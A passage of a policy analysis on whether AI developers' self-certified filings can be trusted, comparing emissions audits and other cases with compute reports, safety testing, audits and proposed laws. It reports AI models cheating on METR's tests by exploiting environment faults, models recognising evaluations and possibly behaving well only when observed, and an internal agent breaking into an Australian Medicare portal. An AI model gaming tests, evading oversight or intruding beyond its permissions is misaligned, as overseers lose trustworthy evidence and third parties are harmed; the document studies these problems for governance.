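Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most likely to have their electricity cut off, so truthful reports worked where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 percent.

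Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central pay and rechecks, because the experiment introduced all three together. Reported pollution rose sharply when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment lasted only two years, so auditors and engineers had little time to start colluding. Plants were also no more likely to file under the new rules. In an average year, about 30 percent of plants in each group submitted no audit, though some of these claimed to be exempt.

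### The cases on one scale

The table compares how definite the certified fact was, how much it cost to check and who stood to gain from checking it.

| What someone certified | How definite? | Cost of a check | Who gained from checking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete merger filing | Mostly definite | Low for a missing filing, high for a missing document | Officials with power to demand records | Thousands of filings a year; an unknown number incomplete |
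| A safe food ingredient | Partly a judgement | High; may need new toxicology studies | Almost nobody, since many claims were secret | At least 1,000 substances without notice |
| Safe Harbor membership | Completely definite | Minutes | Almost nobody | 206 false claims in 2008, 427 in 2013 |
| Diesel emissions | Definite | Under $100,000 for three cars | Researchers looking for something else | About six years of undetected cheating |
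| Gujarat emissions, old rules | Definite | About $800 per audit | Nobody; an honest auditor could lose the client | 29 percent false readings |
| Gujarat emissions, new rules | Definite | About the same, plus rechecks | Auditors, whose pay depended on accuracy | About 5 percent false readings |

Safe Harbor membership was the most definite fact in the table and by far the easiest to check, yet false claims doubled in five years. Nobody lost money when a company lied about its membership, and customers had no reason to read the list. Therefore, even when a fact can be certified, someone needs a reason to check it. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this because it changed only the auditors' incentives and the supervision of their work, while the pollutants, legal limits and instruments stayed the same.

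Better incentives alone would have done little to improve the self-certification of food ingredients. A well-paid, independent toxicologist would probably catch careless reasoning, but might still disagree with another toxicologist about whether the evidence was enough. The authority could not pay for accuracy the way Gujarat did, because it would have no true reading to compare the expert's opinion with.

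### What carries over to AI developers

Like factory emissions, training compute can be measured in a unit, and two engineers with the same logs should get similar answers. Judging by these cases, an authority that receives compute figures but never checks them should expect some to be false. The site and the number of chips are even easier to determine, and resemble merger values. A developer's claim that its model is safe resembles a food company's claim about a new ingredient, but is harder to assess because AI evaluators have not had the decades that toxicologists have had to agree on methods.

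AI has very few filers, which makes checking easier. The researchers in Gujarat rechecked one reading in five because there were hundreds of plants, but an authority with 20 filings a year could check all of them. Larkfield's run on 50,000 chips for 90 days would cost $216 million at two dollars per chip-hour, and a $200,000 inspection would add about 0.1 percent to that cost.

But a small number of filings also makes patterns harder to detect. KKR had to make more than 100 filings between the start of 2021 and the suit in January 2025, so the Justice Department could cite repeated faults as evidence of a systemic failure. A developer that files twice a year can more plausibly call one false figure a mistake. The authority will also find it hard to estimate how honest the industry is. If each filing had a 10 percent chance of being false, there would still be a 12 percent chance that all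 20 filings in a given year were true.

Random assignment is also weaker in a small industry. An auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one factory could work for hundreds of others. If five developers buy nearly all AI audits, an auditor assigned to one of them may still hope to sell it other services or get a job there, so central payment would not completely remove the conflict of interest.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Volkswagen sold its diesels for about six years before the EPA accused it, and the KKR case had been in court for almost two years by December 2026. A training run takes a few months, and a developer may replace the resulting model within a year. Even the FDA's proposed review of up to 360 days could end after the model has been replaced. The authority can still fine a company years later if the law requires the company to keep its logs that long, but a late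 fine cannot stop the run. To stop a run, the authority needs to compare the filing with chip and electricity records in the first weeks.

Gujarat's bonuses also relied on a settled way to measure pollution. Engineers could repeat an auditor's reading with the same kind of instrument, and a large gap usually meant the auditor had been careless or dishonest. An AI model is easier to recheck in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same copy if one finds a better way to prompt it. Cutting an evaluator's pay for every such difference would discourage evaluators from looking for better methods. An authority could fairly tie pay to accuracy only on narrower facts, such as whether the evaluator ran the agreed test on the agreed copy and reported every result.

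## Why certification fails for hard-to-verify risks

An inspector can check a chip count against the logs. But if a company claims that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, or that it will stay within its instructions, people may not know whether this is true until something goes wrong.

The argument against certifying claims about hard-to-verify risks has three premises. First, a penalty deters a false statement only if someone could later prove it false and hold the signer responsible. Second, no current test can establish in advance whether a model is safe from these risks. Third, the law rarely punishes a developer that sincerely makes a false claim or hedges its claim until it means almost nothing. If all three are true, even a very large penalty will do little to make statements about risk more reliable.

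### How the penalty loses its force

A lie in a filing pays unless the chance of punishment *p* times the fine *F* exceeds the gain *G*. For a lie, *p* is roughly the chance *d* that someone shows the statement to be false, times the chance *k* that the authority can then prove the officer knew it:

*p* = *d* × *k*

Brackwell gains $9.6 million by releasing its model a week early. Suppose it lies about its chips, and *d* is 50 percent and *k* is 80 percent because leases and emails show what the officer knew. Then *p* is 40 percent, and any fine above $24 million deters the lie. If Brackwell instead lies about whether the model can help build a weapon, *d* might be 30 percent and *k* only 5 percent, because the officer can point to some reassuring tests. Then *p* is 1.5 percent, and the fine has to exceed $640 million. If the officer sincerely believed the claim, there was no lie to prove,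 so the size of the fine makes no difference.

A law can also punish carelessness, as SB 53 does. This works best where experts agree on a test, because an officer who skips it is plainly careless. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found no single broad safety test that evaluators apply consistently across the leading models. Organisations differ in the dangers they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the way they judge the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. A court could still find a developer careless for running no tests, but it would struggle to say which of two serious testing programmes was good enough.

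Hedging is even harder to punish, because an honest scientist might well write "We found no evidence of meaningful help beyond existing tools in the settings we examined" whether the testing took a year or an afternoon.

Certification still restrains an officer who has seen bad results. If Brackwell's testers watched the model give effective help with a weapon, and the officer then signed that it could not, the test records would prove the lie. But this also gives the company a reason not to test thoroughly. The argument against certification applies mainly to claims of safety. A developer can certify a danger it has found far more easily than it can certify that no danger exists, because one success proves that a model can do something, but no number of failures rules it out.

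Five separate problems prevent tests from settling a claim of safety, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

### The model does not exist yet

An officer who files before training can only predict what the finished model will do. Predictions work best when the new model is a small step from an old one. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create dangers from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. When METR later tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found an improvement in line with the existing trend. The model's *50 percent time horizon* was about 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long.

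METR's judgement held up, but it also depended on the model's design, training incentives and access to tools not changing in any important way. A developer that plans a new kind of training cannot rely on the same reasoning. The companies that most need a forecast therefore often have the least evidence to base it on.

### Failed attempts do not prove absence

Even when the model exists, a run of failures leaves some doubt, although more attempts reduce it. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After the 40 failures in Larkfield's hacking test, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

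Even that limit assumes an attacker does no better than the testers on each attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, vary with who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. They warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

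A model can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment, and METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

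| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and would not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert's judgement. An officer who certified "a time horizon of 11.3 hours" without explaining the method would give officials a false sense of precision.

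### The model may recognise the test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behavior in real use if the model can detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could classify 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the three commercial model families tested, the newest model scored highest.

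This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite other evidence that models sometimes do so unprompted. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of certain runs. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training.

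Officials can learn nothing from a test if badly behaved models recognise it and behave well during it. Suppose one model in ten tends to sabotage its users' work, and a well-behaved model passes the test 95 percent of the time. If a badly behaved model does not recognise the test, it passes only 20 percent of the time, so a pass reduces the chance that the model is badly behaved from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If it recognises the test and behaves well, it also passes 95 percent of the time, so the chance stays at 10 percent after a pass.

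The real effect may be much smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved almost the same as before. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's behaviour because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

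Making tests more realistic makes them harder for AI models to recognize, but only up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace for the UK government's AI Security Institute, with AI models as research assistants. When the tasks were ordinary programming, the models could hardly distinguish the simulation from real use, and even the best was right only 62 percent of the time. When the tasks gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they found the simulation more test-like. A realistic setting does not make an unusual request look ordinary, and the most important tests often involve unusual requests.

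Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They described the result for one of the models, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, as initial evidence, and warned that they might miss a model that misbehaved only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Road tests eventually exposed Volkswagen's software, but nobody yet has an equally dependable way to check how a model behaves in every situation that matters.

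In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean test record can therefore mean either that the model behaves better or that it is harder to catch. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

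### Tools and training change the model later

People rarely use a model exactly as the developer tested it. They connect it to search engines, programming tools and company databases, usually through a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model instructions and lets it act. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that, on one measure, the same scaffold raised one model to the top of the scale and left another model unchanged. A developer therefore can't test the model alone and add a standard allowance for the tools people will use.

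The paper recommends that evaluators state the exact configuration they tested and which claims the results support. But a certified result for version 3 of L4 would be weak evidence about version 4, or about version 3 with different tools. If Larkfield released the model's parameters publicly, anyone could train it further, and no list of configurations could cover every resulting version.

### The developer does not see all internal use

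Much can happen inside a company before anyone there notices, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July attack on Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a research model that the company used only internally. A certificate due at public release would not have covered the model.

OpenAI then searched its records for other incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, so OpenAI was still learning what its systems had done up to eleven months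 earlier.

Here the facts were definite and recorded, but nobody had read the records. Better monitoring can fix that problem, but it cannot fix the other four in the same way, because the answers they concern are not recorded in a log.

### What OpenAI could have certified about Astra

OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, sort dangerous capabilities into levels such as High and Critical. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

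On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, based on expert opinion and preliminary tests from the previous few days. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model met the definition of Critical.

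| Possible statement | Certifiable on 7 August? | Certifiable on 1 September? |
|---|---|---|
| "Astra got these scores on these tests." | Yes | Yes |
| "Astra is below the Critical level." | No | No; OpenAI believed the opposite |
| "Astra is at the Critical level." | No | Only as the company's judgement |
| "Astra broke out of a well-defended browser in a test." | Only if it had already done so | Yes, with the test record |
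| "Astra is safe to release." | No | No |

OpenAI's statement in August that "we cannot rule out the Critical level" would have been true whether or not Astra was at that level, and would also have been true of a model that OpenAI had hardly tested. The statement was useful because OpenAI also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. An officer could have certified which projects had stopped and when, and an inspector could have checked.

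By September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws nobody had known about. In other tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. Other people could examine a record of each success.

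Even then, applying the word "Critical" required judgement. The browser and the operating system are strong examples, but the first condition requires "many" real-world critical systems, and experts might disagree about how many that is. This matters less when a company announces that its model is dangerous, because a company that exaggerates the danger mostly accepts extra restrictions, while one that underestimates it gets to release sooner.

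In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In tests of attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. An officer could certify both results if the filing gave the number of attempts and the settings. But Astra did not refuse 8.5 percent of the requests, and an attacker can send many more. Other safeguards might stop those attempts, but whether they would stop enough of them is a matter of judgement.

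### What a filing would have said about the Medicare breach

The Australian case concerns whether a model follows its instructions. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no evidence the agent reached patient records, but admitting that its models "took actions we did not intend".

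At the start of June, an officer could have promised, sincerely as far as anyone knows, that the agent would stay within its instructions. That promise would have been a forecast, and it would have turned out to be wrong. A law requiring the officer to certify a statement about the past, such as "no agent of ours has entered an Australian government system without permission", would have seemed safer.

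| Signing date | Was the sentence true? | Could the authority punish it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Not known to be false | No |
| 1 July | No, but OpenAI had not noticed | Only under a rule that also covers honest mistakes |
| 8 August | No, and the Hugging Face attack was a warning | Perhaps, as careless |
| 13 August | No, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach | Yes, if the law counts what staff know |

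The officer would have been honestly unaware of the breach for almost two months. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and Information Age's timeline shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September, 84 days after the breach by TechRadar's count. It emailed a public mailbox, where the agency's security staff found the message the following afternoon.

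A duty to correct filings would have helped with the second part of this delay but not the first, because a company cannot correct an error it has not discovered. If OpenAI had certified the sentence in July and had ten business days from 12 August to correct it, the deadline would have been 26 August, 15 days before the email.

The threat of a challenge would have done little either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have remained undiscovered without his company's email. The value of *d* for a false statement about the breach would therefore have been close to zero unless OpenAI revealed the falsehood itself.

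Kwon said OpenAI stayed silent for a month because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. A heavy penalty for inaccurate statements could make a company even more cautious, so a correction rule should accept an incomplete first report if it is clearly marked as incomplete. The rule would also have to define what to report. In September, OpenAI said the AI community still had no clear standard for reporting cases where models do things their developers did not intend, especially when the result doesn't look like an ordinary security breach (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

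### Certifying procedures instead

One reply is that an officer should certify only what the company does to control a risk, not the size of the risk. This works well for unseen internal use. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. This had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The contrast with 84 days comes from OpenAI's own account, but investigators could check it against dated alarms and emails.

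The rules could also require each filing to state the share of agent activity that staff or automated monitors have reviewed. "We know of no breaches" is much stronger evidence when a company has reviewed 98 percent of its records than when it has reviewed 2 percent. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. The company could certify that statement if it added dates, the search method and the total number of transcripts, though this would not prove that the method could detect every breach.

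Certifying a procedure helps less when the test itself is in doubt. Larkfield could carry out an excellent test and still miss a dangerous model that recognised it was being tested. A true statement about a procedure can also impress people more than it should. For example, OpenAI could certify that METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR points out that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and it supports this kind of evaluation, but it tells the public not to treat the result as robust formal oversight.

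### Numbers and scored forecasts

A second reply is to make developers state their doubts as numbers. "Cannot rule out" could mean a chance of 1 percent or 90 percent, and officials would prepare very differently for each. Numbers also make some lies provable. If OpenAI had filed "5 percent" on 7 August while its experts' internal estimate was 60 percent, a leaked memo could have exposed the difference. But an officer who is sincerely overconfident will file 1 percent without lying, and nobody can prove a single probability wrong.

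Forecasts of test results can go further, because an authority can score them later. Before training, Larkfield might file the probability that its finished model will solve at least five of the 40 hacking tasks. After training, an outside tester runs the test. One common measure, the *Brier score*, is the square of the difference between the filed probability *r* and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Larkfield's true belief is *q*, its expected score is:

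*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

The expected score is lowest when *r* equals *q*, so Larkfield does best by filing what it believes. Any other number raises the expected score by (*r* − *q*)². If the company believes 60 percent, an honest filing has an expected score of 0.24, and a falsely reassuring 5 percent has one of about 0.54. If the authority charged $20 million times the score, the false filing would cost Larkfield about $6 million more on average.

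The honest company would still pay $4.8 million on average for being uncertain. The authority could instead subtract from Larkfield's score the score of an independent forecaster who answers the same question. Larkfield can't influence the forecaster's score, so subtracting it leaves the reward for honesty unchanged. The authority could also publish each developer's scores without charging anything and let officials give less weight to developers with poor records.

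Scored forecasts therefore partly solve the problem of the untrained model, and they penalize sincere overconfidence without requiring proof of bad faith. But scoring needs many results, and a developer with two large runs a year will take a long time to build a record. It could forecast several tests for each run, but the results would tend to be correlated. The developer must also not control the test, or it could make its forecast come true by training the model to do badly.

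The filing would also have to specify in advance how to score the forecast. If Larkfield forecasts whether a model's time horizon will exceed 48 hours, and the result is like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer would be no if cheating counts as failure and yes under the other two scoring methods.

The scores can make developers more honest about events that happen often enough to count, but they are almost useless for rare disasters. Suppose Larkfield thinks its model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but files a forecast of 0.1 percent. If the charge is $20 million times the score, this lie costs Larkfield about $7,200 on average. Raising the charge would not help much, because authorities cannot wait for enough catastrophes to learn which developers forecast them well.

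### Liability after harm

The last reply is to let companies say what they like about safety but hold them to *strict liability*, meaning that a company pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful and sincere. This addresses the central weakness of certification, because the court doesn't need to determine what the officer believed. It also gives developers a good financial reason to look for their own mistakes.

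But a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but Larkfield's owners can expect to lose only $200 million, a tenth as much. They will spend too little on prevention even if they estimate the risk correctly. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though an insurer would find it just as hard to judge the model beforehand.

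For liability to work, someone also has to discover the harm and trace it to the model. Without OpenAI's email, a claim over the Medicare breach might have failed at this step. Even a successful claim might have produced modest damages, since OpenAI found no evidence that patient records were exposed. Liability works best for visible injuries with an obvious cause and a victim who can sue, and worst for secret intrusions or disasters whose damages exceed what the responsible company can pay.

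Liability can also discourage candour in filings. If Larkfield reports a 5 percent chance that its model could help with a serious cyberattack, and an attack follows, the victims' lawyers will use that estimate to argue that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. A law that relied on both filings and liability could prevent claimants from using an honest risk estimate as proof of fault, but still let them use the chip logs, test records and emails.

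## Adding audits, safety cases or prior approval

Larkfield's chief technology officer can truthfully certify that the risk committee voted four to one to let 200 engineers use L4, the company's new model. An official who reads this still doesn't know whether Larkfield follows its own safety rules, whether those rules are strict enough, or why the majority thought the risk acceptable. Even if the dissenter was right, the filing gives nobody outside the company the power to prevent the model's use. Legislators can fill these gaps by adding audits, safety cases or prior approval, but each is more burdensome than self-certification.

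### What each addition supplies

A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer did what its written safety framework says it does. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires staff to review the activity logs of its AI agents every four hours, or 2,190 times a year. If staff skipped 5 percent of these reviews, the officer who signs the filing may never have checked for gaps, but an auditor who checks 60 scheduled reviews at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was skipped.

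But the auditor takes the framework as given. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its risk process to models it has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight. If OpenAI ignored some other risk from internal use, an auditor might still find that it had fully complied with the framework.

In an *independent assessment*, an assessor judges whether the framework is good enough. The assessor might object that reviewing an agent every four hours is far too slow when it can do serious damage in ten minutes. A sample of log entries can't settle that objection, because Larkfield could have carried out every review on time and still be reviewing too rarely.

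A safety case explains how the facts support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both developing and deploying models.

In a safety case, Larkfield might argue that L4 is acceptably safe for its engineers to use for two independent reasons. L4 can't break into other computer systems, and it couldn't reach them anyway because it runs on machines with no internet connection. L4's score of zero on 40 hacking tasks supports the first reason, and a failed attempt by specialists to get data out of the building supports the second. When L4 solves 11 of the 40 tasks in September with better software, a reader can see that the first reason no longer holds and that the argument now depends on the missing internet connection. An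 official with only a list of certified facts would have to work this out alone. A company that wants to use its model may look only for arguments in favour, so somebody else has to check the safety case for flaws.

Prior approval requires the developer to wait when the evidence is inconclusive, though it adds no knowledge of its own. Of the three additions, only prior approval guarantees an official decision before any harm occurs.

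### The steps in H.R. 9925

The July 2026 text of H.R. 9925, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, adds outside review in stages based on company size.

| Developer | Money test over 36 months | Outside review | What the reviewer must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | None | Nothing |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly compliance audit | Has the company substantially followed its framework? |
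| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus an assessment at least every six months | Is the framework good enough? |

If Larkfield is a large developer, it must register and hire an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records and talk to staff, though Larkfield may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. In the report, the auditor must explain any material departure from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

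Brackwell, with turnover of $50 billion a year, would probably count as very large. It would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a body that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has licensed to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a model meets this standard, because they could differ on how many new medicines would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

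Suppose the verifier finds Brackwell's monitoring inadequate. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and Brackwell at the same time, so the company can't soften it first. Brackwell has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and by day 30 Brackwell must send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary with its own report. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may issue an emergency order to suspend the model.

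After a critical report, the government can do little short of issuing an emergency order. Brackwell must describe its response, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to carry out the recommendations, though later regulations might. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of verification, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let officials push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Letting officials order specific fixes by a deadline would meet this request without requiring government approval for every run.

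The assessment duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client, or 90 days after a company becomes very large, whichever is later. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

### Illinois and California

Illinois requires audits of developers, while California has mainly regulated the auditors.

| Law or bill | Must a frontier developer get an audit? | Who may carry it out? |
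|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9925 | Yes, if large | An independent auditor; for very large developers, also a licensed verifier |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from the start of 2027 | An independent auditor |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A registered auditor, with or without an optional state credential |
| California, SB 1119 | Only for child safety, if it runs a companion chatbot | An independent auditor |

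California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers can still assess themselves under both laws, however. Neither law makes an audit a condition of doing business, though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

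AB 1405 restricts who may sell audits of compliance with state law. From 2029 these auditors must register with the state and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client company for what is being audited. SB 813 adds an optional credential for verification organisations. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

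California requires audits where the danger is more familiar. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to get an independent child-safety audit, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. By contrast, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers only to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk.

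California's order of events has an advantage, because Illinois's audit requirement may take effect before there are enough competent auditors. But if audits are voluntary, few firms will train auditors, and the developers that most need an audit can decline one.

H.R. 9925 would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning outside audits. It would probably displace Illinois's audit duty, but California's registry might survive because its duties fall on auditors. Representative Trahan's revision, as Lau and colleagues describe it, would let Illinois keep any stricter rule.

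### The case for stopping at notification

Supporters of notification alone can point out that a filing takes Larkfield an afternoon, while thirty idle days cost it $144 million. They can add that the delay brings little benefit if the authority can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Suppose an authority reviews 20 runs a year, one of which would otherwise cause serious harm. It delays a fifth of the 19 harmless runs by thirty days each, which costs their developers about $547 million. It also has a 60 percent chance of delaying the dangerous run, and the delay gives the developer time to find and remove the danger. Approval is then worth its cost if the harm exceeds about $910 million. If the reviewers are guessing, and so are no more likely to delay the dangerous run than a harmless one, the harm has to exceed $2.7 billion. If only one run in 200 is dangerous, the harm has to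 exceed about $9.6 billion even with a 60 percent chance of delaying that run.

These figures support notification while disasters are unlikely or small and tests are poor. They may not support it for a model that could help cause a pandemic, which might do far more than $10 billion of damage. The calculation omits what the public loses while waiting for a useful model, and including that loss would strengthen the case for notification. It also assumes that the chips sit idle during the review, which developers could avoid by filing early enough.

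### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, proposes regulating AI companies rather than individual models. Its sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. The paper doesn't choose among the possible duties, which range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

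The best argument for requiring more than notification is that a filing about one training run would leave out some of the worst risks, because they don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has it.

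They also doubt that training compute will keep identifying the right models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Every threshold also requires a legal definition of a "new model", but developers constantly adjust, combine and extend old ones. A company-wide rule can avoid this definition by requiring regular reports on any major new capability the company has found.

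Companies might try to avoid regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts already know how to look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies develop frontier AI that the attempt would be obvious. They are less confident about dangerous models from smaller firms, and admit they have no very good answer if such models spread widely.

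A spending test can miss a large run as well. Larkfield's 87 days on 100,000 chips cost about $418 million at the rent assumed earlier. If the company spent another $300 million on research that year and planned to spend no more the next, it could train a model at three times the American compute threshold without being covered. An authority also can't learn from regular reports when a run will start. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require extra notice of decisions likely to bring a substantial increase in capability or risk, but an officer would have to judge what is "substantial".

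The two approaches work better together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider mixed triggers. A company's spending can determine whether it needs audits of its security and management, while any developer can be required to file when it commits chips to a large run.

### Letting notification grow

Belfield describes a path from notification to safety cases and then approval, with a separate official decision before release. The safety case would cover a run's expected capabilities, security measures and testing plans. He compares approval for a run to the consent that some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches already need. He argues that the extra burden is small because a company already assesses risks before such an expensive project. That argument holds for the work of writing a safety case, but much less for the time spent waiting for official approval.

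In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. These checks could happen during a run because people can test a partly trained model. Stopping the whole run for a week would cost Larkfield about $34 million per check. The company could instead save a copy of the model for reviewers and keep training unless the reviewers found a problem.

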